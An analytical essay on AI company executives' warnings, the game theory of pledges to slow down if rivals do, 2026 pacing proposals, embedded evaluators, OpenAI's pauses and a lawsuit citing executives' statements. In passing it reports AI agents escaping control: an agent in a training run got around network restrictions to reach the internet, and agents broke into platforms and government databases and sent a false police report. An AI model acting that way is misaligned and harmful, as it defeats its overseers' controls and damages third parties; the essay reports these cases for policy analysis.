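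Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to get a job at Anthropic, which would make the practice seem more appealing than it is. His larger complaint is that Anthropic draws its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race to superintelligence. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that the less reckless companies are "very visibly not on top of the challenges".

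*AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon, who saw the same problem from inside, said Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible company and was therefore racing to get there first. Amodei has called it an "outrageous lie" to say he thinks only he can build AI safely. Both men could be telling the truth, since a company's staff may believe something that its chief executive does not. But if Coxon is right about the staff, many of them are racing to get there first, which Amodei says is not what the Race to the Top means.

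The industry's history gives some reason for suspicion. Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 so that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Each new company was supposed to make AI safer, but it also gave the existing companies another competitor. Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

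Amodei admits that although the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He claims that by operating in this way Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. This is the right comparison, but it is very hard to make, as an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 25% with Anthropic in the race and would be 27% without it. By taking part, the company lowers the risk by two percentage points, and Amodei has a good defence. Now suppose the risk would be only 22% without Anthropic, because its presence makes rivals hurry. By taking part, it raises the risk by three points, and the defence fails. The effects might break down like this:

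| | Risk without the company | Points removed by its safety work and example | Points added by speeding up rivals | Risk with the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defence works | 27% | 5 | 3 | 25% |
| The defence fails | 22% | 2 | 5 | 25% |

The last column is the same in both rows. Even someone certain that the risk was 25% would not know whether Anthropic had raised or lowered it, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. Amodei's estimate therefore can't establish whether he has been reckless. Researchers could look for clues, such as whether rivals adopted a safety practice soon after Anthropic did, or brought a release forward after one of Anthropic's. Converting those clues into percentage points of catastrophic risk would still be guesswork. The differences in the table are also smaller than the gap between Amodei's 2023 and 2025 estimates.

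A company can also stay in the race without leading it. In a footnote, Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should take advantage of this. If, in the first row, Anthropic dropped to second place and so removed four points of risk instead of five but added only one instead of three, the total risk would be 24%. That is lower than if it led or left, so Amodei would be right to have founded the company but wrong to keep it in front.

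### Hassabis's objections to the 2023 moratorium

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023. Hassabis later explained that a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". He said that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world, including China, needed to stop. He also asked who would have monitored the moratorium.

Hassabis thought a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium on AI during which engineers kept building better chips and data centers. When it ended, "the proverbial programming prodigy in his parents' garage" would have a home computer as powerful as today's data centers. The race now has a few leaders who know one another, which gave him some hope. After the moratorium, he said, everyone would depend on "random actors".

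The garage example is an exaggeration. If chips double in performance for the same price every two years, they improve by a factor of 32 in ten years, but the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so matching one would still take thousands. A training run that costs $1 billion today, however, would cost about $30 million, which many companies and nearly every government could afford. Hassabis has therefore identified a real problem with a long pause that covers only AI models, but it hardly applies to the six-month pause in the letter, during which chips would improve by less than a fifth.

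A longer pause could avoid the problem if it also limited chips. Amodei already wants governments to keep advanced chips from China, so he evidently thinks they can control hardware to some degree. Controlling it everywhere would be much harder and would do more damage to industries unrelated to AGI.

Hassabis's point about monitoring counts against a voluntary pause, but the signatories had asked governments to impose one if the companies did not stop. Yudkowsky also refused to sign, for the opposite reason. He thought governments had to ban frontier development outright and shut down the computers that made it possible.

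Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that nobody would have known what to do with the time. In September he wrote that studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so in his view the objection no longer applies. It is still unclear when a pause should end. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore responds to a call from Anthropic by asking, "a pause toward what, exactly?" Some campaigners have proposed an end point, such as scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, but they have not said who would measure the consensus or how much disagreement would be acceptable.

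### Blame and policy

An industry may need a pause even if none of its executives is reckless. Suppose five companies are in the race and the total risk is 25%. If one of them left while the other four carried on, the risk would rise to 27%, but if all five stopped together, it might fall to 5%. A government that could make them all stop would have an excellent reason to do so, without accusing any executive of recklessness. Russell seems to see the situation this way. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow the game of Russian roulette, but he was fairly sympathetic to the executives.

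A pause could also fail even if the executives are guilty of recklessness. If Amodei were extremely reckless, China would still have just as many chips, inspectors would find it just as hard to detect a hidden training run, and nobody would be closer to agreeing on when the pause should end. A campaigner who has proved recklessness still has to show that her pause would cover the right countries and hardware.

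Recklessness does bear on who should be in charge. Karpf objects to letting the leading company set the pace for the whole industry. Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in November he proposed extending that power to training and to use inside the companies. A legislature could also give or refuse the public's consent to the risk, which is missing from all of his defences. But the American Congress can't consent for the people of India or Brazil, who would be in the same danger.

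## Promises to slow down if others do

An executive who thinks no company can safely stop alone can still promise to slow down if his rivals do. He then seems to be neither just advertising, because he offers to act on his own warning, nor reckless, because he carries on only while stopping would achieve nothing. But an executive who feared nothing could make the same promise, since he has to do nothing until his rivals slow down.

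### When an executive would keep the promise

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows when a promise to slow down if others do is worth keeping. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race. The scores here are invented and count only money. If both slow down, each saves a lot of money on chips and scores 3. If both race, they spend that money without either getting ahead, and each scores 1. If only one races, it takes the other's customers and scores 4, while the other scores 0.

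| Counting only money | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival slows down, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So the company races whatever the rival does, the rival reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down is worthless here, because the company would break it even if the rival kept its own. The company would still be glad to make the promise, since the rival might believe it, slow down and leave the market open.

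Now suppose the executives also think racing is dangerous. They expect that if either company races, this adds a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would take 10 points from each company. This lowers both expected scores by 2 points in every cell where at least one company races.

| Counting money and danger | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Company races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

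This is an assurance game. The company now does better by slowing if its rival slows (3 instead of 2), and still does better by racing if its rival races (−1 instead of −2). Each company wants to do what the other does, so each would keep its promise if it trusted the other. An executive who sincerely says "I will slow down if they do" is saying that he is in this game.

He also has to be fairly sure that his rival will slow down. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing gives him 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average and racing gives him 2*q* − (1 − *q*), so he should slow only when *q* is above one half. This condition is harder to meet with more companies. Suppose he has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, and each has an 80% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all four will is only 41%, so he races. The other four reason the same way, and nobody slows down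 even though all five were sincere. If each were 90% reliable, the chance would be 66% and they would all slow down. Inspections that make the companies trust each other slightly more could therefore lead all of them to slow down.

The danger scores are based on the assumption that two racing companies are no more dangerous than one, which favours the executives. If each racing company took 2 points off everybody's score, both would get −3 by racing together, and a company that slowed alone would get −2. Each company should then slow down whatever its rival did, which is close to what Newport demanded. So an executive who would slow down with others but not alone is claiming that his company adds very little to the danger while its rivals are racing but would add a lot if they had stopped, which is hardest to believe of the company in the lead.

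Support for a law that slows everyone is weaker evidence of fear than it looks. An enforced slowdown would raise each company's payoff from 1 to 3 even in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither company is afraid.

### From company policies to a petition

The companies' earlier written promises did not depend on what rivals did. Sanders (2026) quoted one from each of three companies in an August letter to their chief executives. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing an AI that reached a critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

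A company that made such a promise committed to stopping alone if its own tests went badly. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop alone. Two of the companies have since loosened their policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The policies now fit the executives' argument better. But a company can test its own models at any time to see whether it should stop, and if stopping depends on its rivals, it can always find one that hasn't stopped.

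In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. Guido Reichstadter, in San Francisco, wanted Anthropic to stop. Michaël Trazzi, in London, asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would halt its frontier development if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This was clever because someone in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, loses nothing by agreeing to it.

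Hassabis and Amodei had both said something similar by March 2026, when Sanders quoted them in his data center bill. The heads of half a dozen companies could meet Trazzi's condition quickly, but Hassabis's also covered other countries, so it would require China's agreement too.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that describes an assurance game. The petition states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

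The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them wanted more. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, who had suggested slowing down in 2024 and is now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. A chief scientist's signature is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's, since raising money isn't his main job. But he risked little by signing once Amodei and senior colleagues at rival companies had signed too.

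### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September 2026. Faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that companies must slow down. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
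2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

The evaluators are meant to create the trust that an assurance game requires. The companies would be agreeing to slow down, and Amodei warned that some forms of such an agreement would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, with good reason, since companies in the prisoner's dilemma above would profit from such an agreement even if AI were perfectly safe.

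He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. A pause would keep the most capable permitted model at today's level, whereas pacing would let it improve, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

Slowing down takes longer than pausing to gain the same amount of time. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. A pause would do that in one or two years, but companies working at half speed would need two to four, because they would still make a year's progress every two years. Amodei did not give a speed, so nobody can work out how long his version would take. A slowdown is also harder to check than a pause. Inspectors enforcing a pause have to find out whether a forbidden training run is happening, but inspectors enforcing a speed limit also have to know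 how fast companies are progressing.

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published at 10 a.m. in New York, and an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Berkowitz overlooks this and calls the reply a shock, saying Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

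Altman was the only one of the three who promised something outsiders could check. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said "we will do the same". He also wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. This is believable because three days earlier, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought companies might need to slow down as automated research advanced and monitoring became less reliable.

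None of the three named a speed or a date. Altman said OpenAI would have more to share soon. In October, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it wanted to combine collective action by the companies with government intervention, and would share concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

Still, the agreement had some value, because each man had now told the others publicly that he wanted to slow down and would look foolish if he later blamed them for making it impossible. But a slowdown also depends on people who did not agree. That month, Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Donald Trump, who had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026,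 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

Three days after that report, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord spread the idea of outside evaluators to more companies, but those terms call for pressing ahead, not for the slowdown that the evaluators were supposed to make possible.

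### Holding the executives to their words

Campaigners and sceptics both demanded that the companies keep their promises. On 10 August, a month before Amodei's essay, Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to "Stand by your words" and "Pause AI development." He argued that the moment described in their policies had arrived, because OpenAI had lost control of a model in July and Anthropic and Meta had found similar escapes in internal reviews.

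His argument was well supported for OpenAI. Three days before his letter, the company had announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack abilities in its next model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). His argument was weaker for the others, because he did not show that Anthropic was failing to follow its own procedures or that Meta had a model whose risks it could not reduce. He also wrote that the companies' top scientists had called for "a pause button". The scientists had asked for tools to pace automated AI research, and many of them may want to adjust its speed rather than stop it.

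The letter is also weak because Sanders sent it to only three companies, leaving out Google and SpaceX. If the three had complied, two major rivals could have carried on. The omission doesn't matter for promises to stop unilaterally, but any executive who has promised to slow down only if everyone else does can easily reply that the condition wouldn't have been met.

On 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, saying he would otherwise treat their statements as a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". This test would be a good way to expose a liar in a prisoner's dilemma, but it works poorly in an assurance game, where even a sincere company will keep racing if it expects its rivals to race. Continuing to race therefore wouldn't prove that Altman or Amodei wanted regulatory capture.

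But Sacks's test is fairer than it first appears, because he challenged the two companies together. Both chief executives had just said that they wanted to slow down, and their companies set much of the pace. They could reasonably answer that competition law limits what they can agree between themselves, but that would not explain a failure to take any step that each could take alone.

People who want a pause complained instead that Amodei offered too little. Amadori of ControlAI wants the limits to be global. Lifland wants America to pause before negotiating. In game-theory terms, this is a way to show China that America is playing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Pausing first risks some of America's lead, but a pledge to slow down only after China does would give China no such evidence. Lifland's plan is still conditional, so he and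 Amodei differ mainly over who should go first and how much to risk on the other side's response.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted first on the evaluators. Six days after Amodei's essay, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic admitted many details were unsettled, including what the evaluators should see, how they should report and who should pay for independent evaluation in the long run.

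On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also begun giving the testing group METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it had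 to leave out.

A company that wants everyone to slow down can reasonably withhold instructions for speeding up AI development, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Either way, rivals who need assurance about Anthropic can't examine most of the best evidence themselves and have to rely on METR's account of it.

Karpf doubts that METR's assurances are credible enough. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose enormous fines. Without that threat, he expects the arrangement to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud. He also worries about pay, because Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn much less will be tempted to apply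 for one, and those who earn as much will probably depend on Anthropic's backers for their salaries.

The redaction notice is a small point in METR's favour, because a captured auditor would be unlikely to begin by telling readers what its host had removed. But the notice doesn't resolve Karpf's objection about power, because METR can report that Anthropic is moving too fast but can't make it slow down, and METR works there only as long as Anthropic allows it.

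### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work without waiting for its rivals, which its executives' argument suggests a company can't do. On 7 August it said that it was pausing some activities and slowing Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described stronger security for its research systems and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Axios reported that the company was also pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks.

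The slowdown did not last long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

OpenAI could fairly say that it had kept the promise Sanders quoted, since it had promised to halt only until it had strong safeguards, and it now thought it had them. But OpenAI itself decided both that the model was critical and that the safeguards were strong enough, and it had a valuable product waiting. The launch came less than four weeks after its first warning about Astra.

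On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The incident shows that OpenAI had been too confident about its own controls less than three weeks after judging itself ready to launch a critical model, though it doesn't mean that the safeguards on the released version of Astra had failed.

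In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Condon counts it as the company's second in three months. He puts the first in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI's own announcements of a slowdown date from August. OpenAI told him it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI lost research time during these pauses while its competitors were free to continue, so the pauses are better evidence than a post on X. They show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and survive. But they look more like a company responding to its own safety problem than one holding back to keep the whole field safe. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, which would have given even a company with no fear of superintelligence a reason to stop. Stopping for eleven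 days doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop for six months or let itself fall behind its competitors.

### The models kept coming

On 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the best performer so far on the Remote Labor Index. Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Wonder, in October. By early December, OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

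Despite the headlines of 12 September, Altman and Amodei had not broken their word, because pacing allows new models and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But almost any series of releases is compatible with pacing. Without a stated speed, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have finished Fable 5.2 in October if Amodei had never written the essay. Karpf, who believes that Amodei is sincere, looked instead at his business decisions and concluded that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

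At the end of November, Amodei made his proposals more specific. He wanted laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limit recursive self-improvement. His fifth principle was pacing itself, under which the government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which Mowshowitz strongly supported. A company pursuing regulatory capture would more likely ask for one weak federal law that overrides the states and protects it from lawsuits, so this is some evidence against Sacks's explanation.

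The limit on self-improvement is the first of Amodei's proposals to include a specific number. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the limit would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even then, the delay would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

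Anthropic's own experiment is a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants to impose on everyone. Anthropic also chose to delay a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else.

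A sincere player in an assurance game would behave much like this, taking steps alone when they require little sacrifice and offering to take harder ones if everyone else does. But so would a company that wanted praise without giving up much. If a sincere company would do what Anthropic has done with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, someone who initially thought Anthropic was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate only to 60%.

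The steps are also weak evidence that Amodei believes his forecast. If he privately expected powerful AI in 2045, he would have little reason to accept a 14-day wait in 2026 except for show, but a wait that short is easy enough to accept for that reason alone.

An executive could make his pledge much more informative by specifying a limit on the speed of development and naming the companies that would also have to accept it. He could sign a public contract to observe the limit once the other companies sign the same contract and admit the same evaluators. If they refused, he wouldn't have to slow down. If they accepted, he would lose the chance to race ahead while they slowed down, which an executive would want in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game. The companies might need the government's permission to sign, and an executive who meant his pledge could begin by asking for it.

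## Executives' statements as evidence in court

Amodei and Altman had no legal duty to do what they proposed in September. On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued five frontier companies, asking a judge in San Francisco to impose such a duty and stop the companies from developing more capable AI. The non-profits based much of their case on the companies' own warnings.

### The complaint

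The consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, the plaintiffs want an order barring each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

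Such an order would freeze each company at its current level. Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5.2 three days earlier, would keep whatever lead it had over the other four. Companies outside the case, including every Chinese developer, could catch up with all five.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a judge order a company to stop one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a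 public nuisance.

Private plaintiffs can use this law only if the practice has cost them money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harm that the companies' models threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023 in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so this part of the case is plausible.

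By 13 November no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Several states have sought similar orders in other courts. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

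### "Defendants are not wrong"

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which all four groups filed together, first describes OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's platform in July, and later cases in which agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then turn to what the companies "tell us" about catastrophe and about machines that will soon improve themselves. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, adding that science and independent experts support the companies' claims.

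The plaintiffs therefore treat the executives' statements as sincere, but their case doesn't depend on it. If a company replied that its chief executive had exaggerated, they could still cite the experts and the incidents. The incidents show only that present systems sometimes get out of control, but the claim that future ones could kill everybody rests on the statements of the experts and the executives. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial and the existential claims speculative. He also objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI as if it were an inability to control it. Nobody can predict every behaviour of an aircraft or a medicine either, and regulators allow both because people can test and monitor them.

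The plaintiffs' use of executives' statements has some of the same faults as the campaign pages. They write that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. The only odds in their opening recital are Amodei's 25%, which he did not give for extinction. They add that this threat includes a large-scale biological attack "according to Amodei", but their source is a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the number. The only date for AGI in the recital comes from Google DeepMind's researchers, who called it plausible by 2030. The plaintiffs define AGI there as AI that at least matches human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, whereas the researchers meant AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults.

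When one side puts part of a statement in evidence, section 356 of California's Evidence Code lets the other side bring in the rest of it on the same subject, a remedy for selective quotation that readers of a campaign page don't have. Anthropic's lawyers could add that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. Google's lawyers could add the researchers' definition.

### Two kinds of admission

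Campaigners who call an executive's statement an admission usually mean that he would not have said it unless he believed it, while lawyers more often mean only that he is an opposing party in the case. The law of evidence has a rule for each meaning. Both rules are exceptions to the ban on hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts.

Section 1220 of the Evidence Code allows a party's own statement as evidence against that party. Section 1222 extends this to statements by people the party authorised to speak on the subject, which would ordinarily include a company's chief executive. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) is similar. The statement need not have hurt the speaker when he made it, and nobody has to show that it is reliable. Courts exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who spoke, but that objection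 has little force when a company's own statement is used against it.

Section 1230, like federal rule 804(b)(3), covers statements against interest. The speaker need not be involved in the case but must be unavailable as a witness. The statement must also have put his money, his legal position or, in California, his standing in the community at such risk that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. This rule is based on reliability, and it is the one that resembles the campaigners' argument.

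A forecast that AGI is two years away easily meets the first rule. It fails the second because a near date helps a company raise money and recruit staff. A warning is more plausibly against the speaker's interest, but Amodei and Altman run companies in San Francisco and could be called as witnesses, so the second rule would probably not apply to them anyway. A lawyer also could not use a warning to bring in a date from the same sentence, because California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Leach* (1975) that the second rule covers only the parts of a statement that themselves damage the speaker. This is similar to the distinction between dates and warnings in the earlier discussion of how far to discount each.

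The table applies both tests to some of the words in the complaint. The third column ignores the requirement that the speaker be unavailable.

| Statement | Usable against the company as its own? | Against the speaker's interest when he made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015: AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Doubtful against OpenAI, which did not exist yet | Hardly, since he went on to predict "great companies" |
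| Musk, 2014: AI is like "summoning the demon" | Doubtful, since he had no AI company to speak for | No, he had no AI product to sell |
| Google DeepMind's researchers, 2025: AGI is plausible by 2030 | Probably, if Google authorised the paper | No, a near date is good for business |
| Amodei, 2025: 25% chance that things go very badly | Yes, very probably | Partly, though it also suits a company known for caution |
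| Anthropic, 2026: insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Yes | Partly, but leaving the risk out could have cost it more |

The oldest quotations are the best evidence that the fear is sincere, but they are the least useful under the first rule. Altman's 2015 blog post has the same problem. The plaintiffs can avoid some of this difficulty by offering such statements to show what the company's leader knew or believed, rather than to prove that AI is dangerous. Statements offered to show knowledge or belief aren't hearsay. They would support an accusation of recklessness, but the plaintiffs would then have to prove the danger with their experts and incidents.

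Even a statement that the judge admits may carry little weight. California's Supreme Court decided in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in cases like this one, so a judge would decide how much weight to give Amodei's 25% estimate. She could accept that he made it and that Anthropic is responsible for it, but still discount it as a guess.

Using executives' words as evidence harms everyone else, because a lawyer who reads the complaint will advise his clients to give fewer warnings. Of the five companies' leaders, Zuckerberg has said the least about extinction, and the plaintiffs could find only a mild passage from him about "many important concerns". No rule protects a company that warns the public in the way that section 1151 of the Evidence Code protects a company that makes repairs after an accident. Under that section, nobody can use the repairs to prove that the company was negligent,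 because companies might otherwise not make them.

Talking about slowing down also carries legal risk. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The public replies to Amodei's September essay would be obvious evidence for such a claim. The companies could therefore face separate lawsuits for building AI too fast and for agreeing to slow down.

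### Puffery

An executive who had to defend a forecast in court might argue that nobody should have taken it seriously. Lawyers call statements of that kind puffery. A seller who promises the best coffee in the world isn't liable to a customer who has tasted better, because no reasonable customer relies on the claim. Roughly, American courts treat a claim as puffery if it is too vague to measure, such as "the future will be amazing", but not if it is specific, such as "this battery lasts ten hours".

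Executives' statements about AGI fall on both sides of that line. Brockman's remark that AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept" would help a lawyer argue that OpenAI's claims are puffery. Hassabis's forecast of a system with all human cognitive abilities in two to three years would be harder to dismiss because it has a date and a definition, although he could defend it as an honest opinion about the future.

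A company that defends an executive's AGI forecast as puffery is, like sceptics who call it hype, saying that the forecast shouldn't be taken seriously, but sceptics accuse him of misleading people, while the company claims he misled nobody because nobody sensible believed him. A frontier company could damage itself by saying this in public. If OpenAI, which raised up to $40 billion in 2025 to pursue AGI, used this defence, its lawyers would be telling a judge that reasonable investors ignore what its leaders say about AGI. The company would also weaken its excuse for racing, since a rival's boasts about imminent AGI would presumably be puffery too.

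The puffery defence might not help in the San Francisco case, because it answers a claim of deception and these plaintiffs don't say that anyone deceived them. They say the companies told the truth about something too dangerous to build. The companies could still argue that the judge should give loose talk little weight, but the incidents would remain as evidence.

Florida's case is closer to the kind of claim that a puffery defense can defeat. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety while knowing the product was dangerous. OpenAI could answer that general reassurances about safety are puffery, or that Altman has been warning the public about AI for years. The second answer would be awkward in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs are quoting those warnings against the company. It may not help much in Florida either, because the state's complaint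 is about suicides and shootings, and Altman's best-known warnings are about superintelligence.

Anthropic has a better defence than calling its warnings puffery. Amodei has argued that the danger is real but that careful developers can make it very small. With that argument, the company can stand by every warning, and the dispute is then about whether its safeguards are good enough, which witnesses can examine in detail.

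### What Anthropic told investors

The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which lawyers checked line by line. A company must file such a statement before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's statement became public on 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November.

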